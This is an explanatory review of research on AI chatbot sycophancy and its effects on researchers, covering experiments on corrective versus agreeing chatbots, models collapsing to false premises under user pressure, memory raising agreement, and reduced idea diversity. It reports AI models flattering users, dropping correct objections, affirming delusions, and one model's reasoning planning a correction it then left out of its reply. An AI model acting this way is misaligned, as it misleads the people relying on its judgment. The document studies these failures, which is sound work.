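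Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other. Both ran on GPT-4.1. Before each answer, a hidden step compared the student's message with the solutions and passed any misconceptions to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with them, while the other did not and usually corrected them.

Students gained an average of 49 points with the corrective chatbot and 5 with the sycophantic one, on a scale where 0 is the original program's performance and 100 is that of a fully repaired one. In quizzes before and after each task, students' wrong beliefs moved towards the truth with the corrective chatbot but did not change significantly with the sycophantic one. The difference between the chatbots probably overstates how much a less sycophantic assistant could help a researcher, because the corrective chatbot had help from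 an answer key, which doesn't exist for a new research idea.

Despite the difference in results, students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When the researchers asked them to compare the two, 12 noticed no difference and 5 mentioned things like tone, formatting or depth of explanation. Only 7 described anything related to sycophancy, such as a chatbot that simply approved their ideas. Yet 12 of the 24 students described chatbots in everyday life that had contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. Only 4 of those 12 had noticed something similar in the experiment.

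The students believed that their programs had improved less with the sycophantic chatbot and that it had suggested fewer alternatives. But some blamed themselves. One thought the poor result came from asking uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because the questions weren't open-ended enough.

Those who noticed the sycophancy did not say that it had affected their work. One recalled that the chatbot "just said my thoughts are right", but had still come to rely on its bad advice. Another had spent several turns trying to fix the chatbot's irrelevant code, and explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". In everyday use, students had tried asking "are you sure?", asking for alternatives or downsides, and using AI less. One had changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to put honesty before validation, but reported that this didn't work.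 Bo and colleagues did not test any of these measures.

Correction did not always help either. One student denied that a model was overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold for new data). The corrective chatbot rightly disagreed, but the student ignored its suggested fixes and later rated its reliability low because it had disagreed.

People outside a conversation can recognise sycophancy when someone asks them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 participants read other people's conversations with chatbots and rated statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". In the two samples that compared flattering chatbots with challenging ones, readers rated the flattering ones more sycophantic. These readers had no stake in the conversation and no problem to solve, and the questionnaire drew their attention to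 flattery. Bo's students had a program to fix and no reason to suspect that the two chatbots differed, so comparing the studies doesn't show which of these factors explains the different results.

### One's own idea in better prose

A chatbot can also mislead an author without praising her. Suppose a researcher types a rough note suggesting that students' test scores dip every spring because the clocks change and they lose sleep. The assistant replies with a paragraph that names the hypothesis, explains the mechanism and adds two predictions. The paragraph is clearer than her note and reads like the view of someone who has thought about the question, but the assistant based it on her note and would have written much the same thing if the clock change had no effect on scores. She now has a better description of her idea, which may help her test it, but no new evidence that it is true.

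A week after writing a paragraph with a chatbot, a person may no longer remember which parts were their own. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of memory with 184 people. Participants came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the ocean. They used a chatbot for half of the problems and worked alone on the rest. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot half of the time. About a week later, they saw the sentences without the original ideas and said whether each idea had been their own or had come with AI support.

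| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 85 |
| Participant | AI | 64% | 80 |
| AI | Participant | 38% | 80 |
| AI | AI | 79% | 79 |

Participants credited the AI with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. They claimed 62% of the AI's ideas as their own when they had written the sentence themselves. Random guessing would give 50%. When the idea and the wording came from different sources, high confidence did not indicate that an answer was right. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model and cover only sentences that participants remembered working on.

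Psychologists explain such mistakes with the source monitoring framework. According to this theory, people infer where a memory came from using details such as the effort of producing the idea, and fall back on cues like familiarity when the details aren't distinctive enough. In the experiment, 58% of participants said they had used writing style as a clue. This would explain the pattern in the table, since people can tell from style who wrote a sentence but not who had the idea.

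Both mistakes can make one opinion look like two. If the researcher credits the assistant with her own idea, she may believe that it reached the same conclusion independently. If she mistakes its suggestion for her own, its approval the following week seems to confirm something she worked out herself. Zindulka and colleagues didn't measure whether participants believed an idea more after getting its source wrong, so this effect on belief is an inference. Their participants also produced 40 small ideas in a single session. A scientist is unlikely to forget who proposed her main theory, but could easily forget who supplied one of the arguments for it.

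### Self-ratings after help from AI

Good prose can also mislead an author about how well she understands her idea. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) notes that a novice with an AI can now produce an essay that looks like an expert's. The paper summarises experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's help. In the first experiment, they scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The usual pattern, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, largely disappeared. Because the comparison was with existing scores, the result doesn't show that AI made people more overconfident than they would have been without it.

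The wider evidence is mixed. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that people who routinely hand work to AI and rarely evaluate themselves show small to moderate declines in how accurately they judge their own performance. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) finds that people used AI on simple tasks more often than they had predicted, and finds no evidence that it saved them time or effort.

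But in an experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no inflation. Participants predicted their scores on a final test of six questions, and on average they underestimated themselves in every condition, by 0.93 questions without AI and 0.53 with AI alone. The differences between conditions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Participants' confidence in individual answers also separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well across conditions. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Fernandes and colleagues, who asked people to judge answers they had produced with an AI. An author who rates a proposal she has polished with an assistant is in the same position as Fernandes and colleagues' participants, since she can mistake the assistant's contribution for her own skill.

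### Whether expertise protects

None of the experiments with sycophantic chatbots tested experts on problems in their own field. Scientists have rated AI-generated hypotheses, but that is a different task from hearing an assistant praise their own. Among Bo's students, those who knew more about machine learning were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, but all 24 were novices, so this may not hold for specialists. Frequent chatbot users were no more likely to notice it either, although it seemed to affect them less. On a quiz scored from −100 to 100, sycophancy lowered the accuracy of their beliefs by about 4 points, compared with about 22 for lighter users. With so few students, this difference is uncertain. In the much larger experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the harm persisted after they accounted for familiarity with AI.

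Beyond this, we can only extrapolate. Expertise could make people either more or less protected against an assistant that only agrees with them. A specialist may know the findings that a one-sided answer leaves out, and she can check objections that a novice has to take on trust. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, support and criticism also swayed people less when they discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's, perhaps because they knew more about their own, although the experiments differed in other ways. But a new idea often goes beyond what even a specialist knows. She also gives the assistant better arguments and more technical language to work with, so when it repeats her view, it may sound more like a colleague.

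Much of the direct evidence on users comes from studies of personal matters. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, also studied close relationships, with over 3,000 participants, some of whom they followed for three weeks. People may defend their conduct towards a friend more fiercely than they would defend a hypothesis, or less fiercely than a theory they have worked on for years. An important similarity is that the assistant gets only one side's account of a quarrel, just as it often gets only the author's account of an idea.

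Bo's debugging task is closer to research, but its mistakes had known solutions and students could measure the program's performance after each change. Even so, most students failed to recognise the sycophancy. An author with an untested theory has no performance score she can use to check whether the assistant's advice is working.

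## What happens to a chatbot's criticism as the conversation goes on?

The students who repaired faulty programs had at most 15 minutes with each chatbot, but a researcher may keep one conversation about her theory open for weeks. Suppose her assistant first raises the earlier objection that her control group receives the same instructions as the treatment group. She explains why this doesn't matter, rewrites a paragraph and asks again. By the tenth exchange, the assistant calls the design strong. Its final answer could read the same whether her revisions resolved the objection or the assistant dropped it after repeated pushback.

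### The text behind each answer

For every answer, an assistant's model processes the conversation so far and predicts, piece by piece, what text should follow. It doesn't form an opinion of an idea and carry it from one message to the next. The conversation includes the researcher's messages and the assistant's own earlier answers, including any praise. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) note in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that the original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so the start of a conversation dropped out after a handful of exchanges. Some current models can take in over a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and stored memory adds details from other conversations.

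A chatbot's replies build on the earlier conversation. This usually helps, since a researcher doesn't want to explain her experiment again in every message. But if the chatbot has already called her design strong three times, a fourth compliment fits the text it is continuing better than a sudden objection.

There are three main explanations for why criticism weakens. The most familiar is that training has rewarded agreement with users, so the model backs down when they push back. Another is that the model stays consistent with its earlier answers. A newer explanation is that models revise their answers whenever new information appears in the context, which is generally useful, but give too much weight to the user's unsupported claims. All three could be true at once, but they have different consequences for an author. If pushback is the problem, she can avoid it by not arguing. If consistency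 is the problem, one generous early answer can make later ones too generous even if she never argues. If the model overweights her claims, just saying what she believes may be enough to weaken its criticism.

### Pressure from the user

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how long models hold a correct position against a stubborn, mistaken user played by a language model. Each conversation opens with a question that contains a false premise, for example that stoplights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The simulated user never concedes and answers each reply with a new argument. The conversation ends after 25 turns, or earlier if the tested model collapses, meaning it asserts the false premise as a general truth. Partial concessions don't count. A second set of questions assumes a stereotype instead of a false fact.

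| Model | False premise: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

These rates are cumulative, so they would rise even if the models' resistance never weakened. A model with a constant 5% chance of collapsing at each turn would collapse within 5 turns in 23% of conversations and within 25 turns in 72%, which is close to GPT-5.6 Terra's record on false premises.

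A better test of whether resistance weakens is the share of remaining conversations that collapse in each stretch. Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed in 42% of the false-premise conversations in the first five turns, 34% of the remaining ones in the next five, then 21%, and then about 7% in each of the last two stretches. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 51% in the first stretch to 86% in the second. The facts Claude still defended after 15 turns were probably the ones it was most confident about from the start, so its falling rate doesn't show that it became firmer. For most of these models, a long argument seems dangerous mainly because the user gets many attempts and needs only one to succeed.

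The quality of the attempts matters too. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns in 20% of conversations against fixed scripts, compared with 50% against the user who adapted. Repetition alone seems even less effective. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which seven models affirmed a repeated false statement in only 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, though these are shares of responses rather than conversations, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a researcher who answers every objection with a new reply is more like the adaptive user than the repetitive one.

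Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic in Tang and colleagues' experiment. The model's position weakened in 44.3% of turns that used them, compared with 20.0% for faulty logical arguments and 21.6% for plain disagreement. An author who mentions that she has spent two years on her theory may be making an emotional appeal without meaning to.

Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The correct position was still in this reasoning in 50–89% of the collapses the researchers could check, depending on the model and the type of question. In the stoplight conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Tang and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the model chooses to please the user. That conclusion goes a bit far, because written reasoning isn't a reliable record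 of why a model answers as it does. The cases do show that a model can produce the right objection and still omit it from its reply.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models in shorter and more natural conversations, each with five messages from a simulated user. In one, a user who is anxious about a performance review presses the assistant to justify manipulating test data. Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26.2% of the 390 scenarios, the lowest share, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%, the highest. The scenarios were designed to be difficult, and models failed least often in science and technology, so these rates probably overstate the risk for a typical researcher.

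The paper also reports that 94% of the failures its judge cited came after the first reply, and concludes that sycophancy builds over turns. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an even spread over five replies would already put 80% of failures after the first. The most common failure, abandoning a position under pressure, also can't happen in the first reply because the model has no position to abandon yet.

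Other evidence suggests that models often back down immediately. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a UNESCO and University College London report in which 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate when researchers pushed back, mostly at the first objection. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested six older models by asking them whether hotel reviews were genuine. Asking "Are you sure?" and inviting the model to reconsider changed 4–11% of answers. Telling the model that it was wrong changed 15–34%, and about three times as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. These changes imply a bigger loss of accuracy than the 6.3 points the paper reports, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

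### Suggestions without an argument

A user can also lead a chatbot to abandon a correct answer by suggesting alternatives. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me!*, tested 17 models on multiple-choice medical questions, spreading the answer options over several turns. The model first chose between the correct answer and a wrong one. Each later turn suggested another wrong answer, and the model could keep its choice or switch. On questions based on the US medical licensing exam, models were on average 16.4 points less accurate than when they saw all the options together, a loss the researchers call the conversation tax.

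They then removed the correct answer, so that the model should have kept choosing "none of the above". This time the average loss was 32.4 points. In a shorter version, after a model correctly rejected one wrong answer, they suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Many models switched to both at nearly the same rate, up to 50%, so a switch was almost no indication of whether the new suggestion was right. Most of the 17 models were older open models, and the newest was GPT-5.2.

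Something similar could happen when an assistant tells an author that none of her explanations for a result works. She keeps suggesting new ones, and each gives the assistant another chance to accept a bad explanation.

An author who knows that the assistant conceded after an argument can take the argument into account. Consider again an idea with a 10% chance of being good and an assistant that initially approves half of good ideas and a tenth of bad ones. The assistant rejects the idea, which lowers the chance to about 6%. The author argues until it gives in. If it gives in equally often for good and bad ideas, she learns nothing from the concession, and the chance is still 6%. If she forgets the rejection and counts the concession as an ordinary approval, she will put the chance at 36%.

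### The assistant's own earlier answers

The strongest support for the consistency explanation comes from *The Dynamics of Delusion*, the statistical study of 19 people's real chats. It separates the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and the influence of each on their own later messages. A delusional message from the user had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved within about half a turn. The effect of the chatbot's delusional messages on its own later ones took two and a half turns to halve, so it accumulated when such messages came close together.

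Averaged over all chatbot messages, the chatbot's own past messages raised the log-odds of it sending another delusional message by 1.09 in the fitted model, which about triples the odds. The user's past messages added only 0.24, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. For the user's delusional messages, the chatbot's past messages added 0.38 and the user's own added 0.39. The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

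But one delusional message can predict the next without causing it. If a conversation stays on a supposed discovery for fifty messages, the chatbot will keep producing similar messages because the topic is the same, and the model could therefore overestimate the influence of the chatbot's earlier messages. The effect may also be larger or smaller in an ordinary discussion of a research plan.

In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) ran a small test of ways to change the course of such conversations. Simulated users presented delusional claims to models including Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Qwen. Models that had affirmed a claim in conversation criticised it correctly when Luthra presented it on its own. Within the conversation, the models criticised the claims openly after each of three interventions: telling the model to be honest, telling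 it that its answers had made the user more confident, and asking it to assess itself. Each time, they returned to affirming the claims within a few turns once the user resumed the original line of discussion.

Luthra's best explanation is that the model's earlier approvals outweigh a brief correction, but the post says this is untested. Presenting a claim on its own removes both the approvals and everything the user has said in support of the claim, so the result fits all three explanations. Most of the interventions were tested on only one model. Removing the emotional content made no clear difference, although emotional appeals were the most effective tactic in Tang and colleagues' experiment. If the pattern holds for research ideas, an author who asks once for brutal honesty gets a more honest answer but can't rely on that honesty lasting through the next few revisions.

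### The weight of the user's claims

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) examine the remaining explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models could answer correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The user's opinion had somewhat more influence than a neutral third party's, but much less than that of a source the prompt described as credible, such as an expert or a reference work. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. If sycophancy were mainly about pleasing the user, the user's opinion should have had the most influence.

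The researchers also varied whether the user would see the answer and could reply, or only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, which counts against the idea that the model adjusts each answer to please whoever will read it. Training could still be responsible, since a model that learned to agree with users might do so even when told in the prompt that no user is watching.

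Under this explanation, sycophancy is harder to remove because the same tendency lets a model accept a good correction. In the study, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Both models followed the credible source only about 1.3 times as often as the user, so Opus was less easily swayed in general but not much better at telling strong support from weak. An author who switches from Sonnet to Opus because it concedes less may find that it is also harder to convince when she is right.

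Experiments on the internals of two small open models suggest the same thing. Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights (the adjustable numbers in a model) that supported deference to the user, then set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces overly positive feedback on a user's work. Their explanation may therefore apply when an author asserts that an effect is well established, but not when the assistant overpraises her draft.

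Models' stated views can also shift when nobody in the conversation is trying to persuade them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views before and after a task. Ten rounds of debate with another model shifted 54.7% of GPT-5's stated views on moral and safety questions. In another test, reading up to 80,000 words by or about figures on one side of politics shifted 27.2% of Grok 4's stated political views and 13.5% of GPT-5's. When GPT-5 searched for material on the topics itself, only 1.7% shifted. Uploading a folder of papers that support a theory resembles the reading test, although a scientific paper may deserve more weight than a political book.

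### Memory and personal context

An assistant's stored memory can carry an author's views into conversations where she hasn't stated them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of everyday chatbot use from 38 American students, who averaged 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice about personal conflicts, with either no added context, the student's past conversation, or a short memory profile based on that conversation. Another language model judged whether the advice pointed out anything the person had done wrong.

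Memory profiles increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout didn't change significantly with a profile, but its agreement rose by 25% with the full conversation. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either. Nobody had argued with the models about the conflicts they were judging, so the increases can't come from pushback. Even an artificial conversation, not taken from any user, raised agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

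In a second test, the students rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Personal context brought the explanations closer to a student's views only when the model could infer them. It often couldn't, because most people don't discuss politics when they ask for help with homework. A researcher's position on her own theory is much easier to infer. If the assistant's memory includes the fact that she is developing a theory of sleep and test scores, its answers in a new chat about the literature may favour that theory from the start.

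These results fit OpenAI's statement that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, and GPT 5.1's result shows that it doesn't have to. The study measured personal advice, so it's unclear whether a memory profile would make an assistant equally lenient about a flawed control group.

### Models that became more cautious

In an experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, some models grew more critical as the conversation went on. One of the researchers played Lee, a fictional user who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. The researchers then tested how five other models would respond after the full conversation, after only its first 50 turns, and with no earlier conversation, presenting the earlier turns as each model's own. Human raters scored the answers.

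GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier answers, which tended to get worse as the conversation history grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer answers and intervened more strongly when the history was longer. They often took responsibility for the earlier answers, as if they had written them, and used the relationship with Lee to steer him away from the delusion. All five models were given the same history of approval, so language models don't inevitably stay consistent with earlier answers.

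This result may not carry over to research, though. By the end of the conversation, Lee believes he can edit reality, and developers train their models to recognise people in danger. A researcher who has become too sure of her theory shows no such signs of danger and sounds just like one who has good reason to be sure.

Drift can also level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far three open models moved away from a stronger model, GPT-4.1, over short conversations. The distance settled around a level that differed between models, and reminders of the original goal reduced it. In some cases it grew again after a reminder, much as Luthra's models returned to approval. The study measured whether models stuck to a task, not whether they agreed with anyone. Levelling off also helps little if an assistant settles at a level where it approves nearly everything.

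Standing instructions may work better than a single request. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated their test with a system prompt (instructions that apply to the whole conversation) telling the model to put accuracy first. GPT-6-Astra's rate of sycophantic conversations fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. Answers also became colder and often ignored what the user had said about their feelings. A second prompt that asked for proportionate warmth avoided most of this and still cut sycophancy by about half or more.

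It's less clear whether such instructions make a chatbot better at telling good replies from bad ones. When Shapira and colleagues told models not to defer to the user, the models deferred less but also accepted less from reliable sources, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87). Pulipaka and colleagues didn't find this problem, but every model they tested always updated on good evidence, with or without the accuracy prompt, so their test can't reveal much about differences. An author who gives such an instruction can expect the chatbot to keep more of its objections after she replies, including some it should drop.

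### Whether newer models are better

OpenAI's models seem to have improved. On difficult cases from American medical journals, GPT-4o lost 16.8 points of accuracy when Guo and colleagues presented the options one at a time, while GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3. When the right response was to reject every option, GPT-4o lost 50 points and GPT-5.2 still lost 29.5. GPT-5.2 Instant was also much safer than GPT-4o with Lee. In September 2026, GPT-6-Astra had one of the lowest sycophancy rates in Pulipaka and colleagues' test, but it still failed in more than a quarter of the scenarios.

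Google's models show no comparable improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest increase in sycophancy from memory profiles, Gemini 3 Pro was among the models that got worse with Lee, Gemini 3.1 Pro collapsed most often by turn 25 on false premises, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of sycophantic conversations. Four research groups got similarly poor results, but the results can't be read as a trend because the tests measured different things and the models differ in size.

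A model's release date is a poor guide to how readily it will go along with a user. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 belong to the same generation, yet one followed the user's suggestion, right or wrong, about a fifth of the time and the other more than three quarters of the time. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 589 histories from the real conversations of 18 people. Larger or newer models did not consistently show fewer of the behaviours linked to delusions, and longer histories substantially increased the rate of harmful responses.

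None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and none followed an untested research idea through weeks of revision. Nearly all used questions with known answers or plainly false claims, because these let an observer tell whether the assistant gave in or had good reason to change its answer. When the assistant drops its objection to the researcher's control group, she has to recheck the protocol to know which happened.

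## Are ideas developed with a chatbot as new as they seem?

A researcher can find out whether her control group is flawed by rechecking her protocol, but she can't find out that way whether her idea is new, because novelty depends on what other people have already thought or are thinking at the same time. She sees only her own conversations, so an unfamiliar suggestion looks original to her even if the assistant has made it to hundreds of others. She can ask the assistant whether the idea is new, but to rely on the answer she needs to know how well it judges novelty.

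### Better ideas that resemble each other

In one brainstorming experiment, people invented toys that used a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that nine participants who used ChatGPT independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", and that 94% of the ideas in the ChatGPT group shared overlapping concepts. People without ChatGPT produced entirely different ideas. Each of the nine could have believed the name was original, because users can't see what the chatbot suggests in other people's conversations.

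AI help often improves the individual idea. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), stories by writers who received ideas from a language model were rated more creative, better written and more enjoyable, but they were less varied as a group. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people working without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The exact size of the difference in diversity is uncertain because it is based on only six comparisons.

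*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) measured quality, novelty and similarity for the same set of ideas. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, business students proposed products costing up to $50 for college students. The researchers took 200 of these ideas and had GPT-4 generate another 200, half of them after it was shown six successful examples. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product, and another group rated how novel it was.

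| Source of the ideas | Purchase intent | Rated novelty | Average similarity within the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.4% | 40.6% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 46.4% | 36.7% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 49.3% | 36.1% | 0.43 |

The last column compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated texts score near 0.

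When GPT-4's ideas were compared with students' ideas, GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 that people most wanted to buy. Its advantage didn't come from better prose, since the students' ideas got about the same ratings after GPT-4 rewrote them in its own style. Raters also scored its ideas only about four points lower on novelty. But they judged each idea by itself, as an author usually does. An idea can seem almost as new as a student's even when it is one of many near-copies, which people can notice only by comparing the whole set.

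### Why one suggestion reaches many people

Suppose 50 researchers working on the same problem each ask an assistant for a hypothesis, and it gives a particular one in 5% of conversations. If one researcher receives that hypothesis, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the other 49 has received it too. If the researchers had instead thought alone, each with a 0.1% chance of coming up with it, the chance of such a match would be about 5%.

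In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) attribute this difference to how knowledge is divided among people. A birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might propose an app that plans hikes around bird migration, an idea few others would have. A language model learns from the writing of millions of such people but merges it into one probability distribution, which every new conversation draws on. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers behind the brick-and-fan study, told Knowledge at Wharton that fewer distinct ideas are to be expected because "they all come from the same underlying distribution".

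Starting a fresh session doesn't make the next suggestion more original. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o generate each product idea in a separate session, the ideas were much less diverse than when they asked for many together. In a single conversation, the model at least has its earlier ideas as input. But staying in one conversation has a drawback that Deng and colleagues call fixation, in which early ideas constrain later ones. If the first suggestion is a device that tracks progress, the next few will probably add tracking to something else.

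Prompting can reduce both problems. Deng and colleagues gave the model different personas of ordinary people, such as a Zumba-loving college student, which made separate sessions explore different ideas but increased fixation within each session. To counter the fixation, they had the model write short titles, revise them to be more different from each other, and then expand them. With both measures, the model's fitness products were more diverse than those of human participants. An author's unusual data or half-formed puzzle might work like a persona, since few other people will give the assistant the same text, but the experiments didn't test this.

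Revising with a chatbot can also make an author's own idea more ordinary. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared people's ideas before and after they refined them with a model, measuring how far each one was from the average of the group's initial ideas. Ideas moved closer to that average when the model led the revision or offered suggestions, but not when it asked questions. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that each round of suggestions in a critique loop may replace something unusual with something more common.

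Researchers disagree about how similar different chatbots' answers are. Jiang and colleagues argued in an influential 2025 paper that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". In their main example, 25 models wrote metaphors involving time, and the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and found a different pattern. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, while others compared time to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Answers about time were also among the least diverse of those for the 12 topics they tried.

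Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise the original paper's threshold for calling two answers alike. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas passed it because they responded to the same prompt. The original paper's pairs passed two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. But Jiang and colleagues hadn't collected answers from people, and many people might also compare time to a river. The dispute matters less to an individual user, who would probably have got the same comparison from another chatbot.

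Combining ideas from several chatbots increases diversity somewhat. Terwiesch and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average similarity, which gave the students a score of 0.77. A mixed set of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.76, not significantly lower. But the best of the four models scored almost as well by itself, so much of the benefit may come from choosing a good model. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) also found that all three model families it tested produced less diverse writing than every group of human writers, and it argues that spreading users across providers doesn't restore the lost diversity.

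Newer models tended to be more diverse than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, was the least diverse of all and proposed unusually many desk organisers. Embeddings may also exaggerate how much more diverse people's ideas are, because people phrase the same thought in different ways. Deng and colleagues found that two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71. This problem seems small in the product study, since 80–90% of the gap between GPT-4 and the students remained after a language model rewrote all the ideas.

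### From products to research ideas

A research idea has to add something to what a field already knows. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, is the best-known early comparison of AI and human research ideas. It involved more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Experts rated ideas generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas written by other experts. In 2025, researchers carried out ideas from both sources, and the scores of the AI ideas fell more. So the AI ideas had looked better as written proposals, relative to the human ones, than they turned out to be.

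The largest study since then is Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They invited the authors of 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to judge AI hypotheses about the questions in their own papers. The procedure had four main steps:

1. A language model extracted each paper's central puzzle, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses. A filter discarded material that gave those hypotheses away.
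2. Twenty-six models from eight providers proposed hypotheses, seeing only the puzzle and the background.
3. Each author received five hypotheses, chosen to differ as much as possible in meaning.
4. The author rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue it.

In total, 6,749 scientists took part. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them.

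The models rarely proposed that an expected effect is absent. Only 0.8% of the papers had such a null hypothesis, but every model proposed one much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper had one, no model proposed any. The gap remained when models received more of the paper, and research agents that could search the web rarely proposed null hypotheses either. A researcher who asks a chatbot why test scores dip after the clocks change will probably get several mechanisms and no suggestion that the clock change has no effect.

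Bao and colleagues treat this as a form of sycophancy, but the evidence for that is weak. The models weren't told which hypothesis the author favoured, and base models, which aren't trained on human preferences, didn't consistently propose more null hypotheses. A more likely cause, which the paper also discusses, is that journals mostly publish positive findings, so models are trained on few null results. The comparison with humans isn't entirely fair, because some authors may have had early results suggesting there was no effect.

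The findings on diversity were more encouraging. Ordinary chat models proposed similar hypotheses to one another, but the hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as diverse as those from the human authors. In the product study, by contrast, one reasoning model was among the most diverse and another was the least diverse. Bao and colleagues gave each model the details of a particular paper, which may have made stock answers less likely.

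A varied list of suggestions can still lead an author back to her own view. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled the ones in their papers. They rated these as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. Overall, how likely they thought a hypothesis was to be true influenced their willingness more than twice as much as how novel they thought it was. An author who asks for ten hypotheses may therefore pick the one closest to hers and count the resemblance as independent support, though one of the ten might well have resembled her idea even if it were wrong.

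The ratings have limits because all participants knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and the hypotheses competed with ideas the participants had already published. More senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses even after accounting for how they rated them, which looks more like reluctance than a judgement of quality. The models also had only one attempt, with no conversation or revision.

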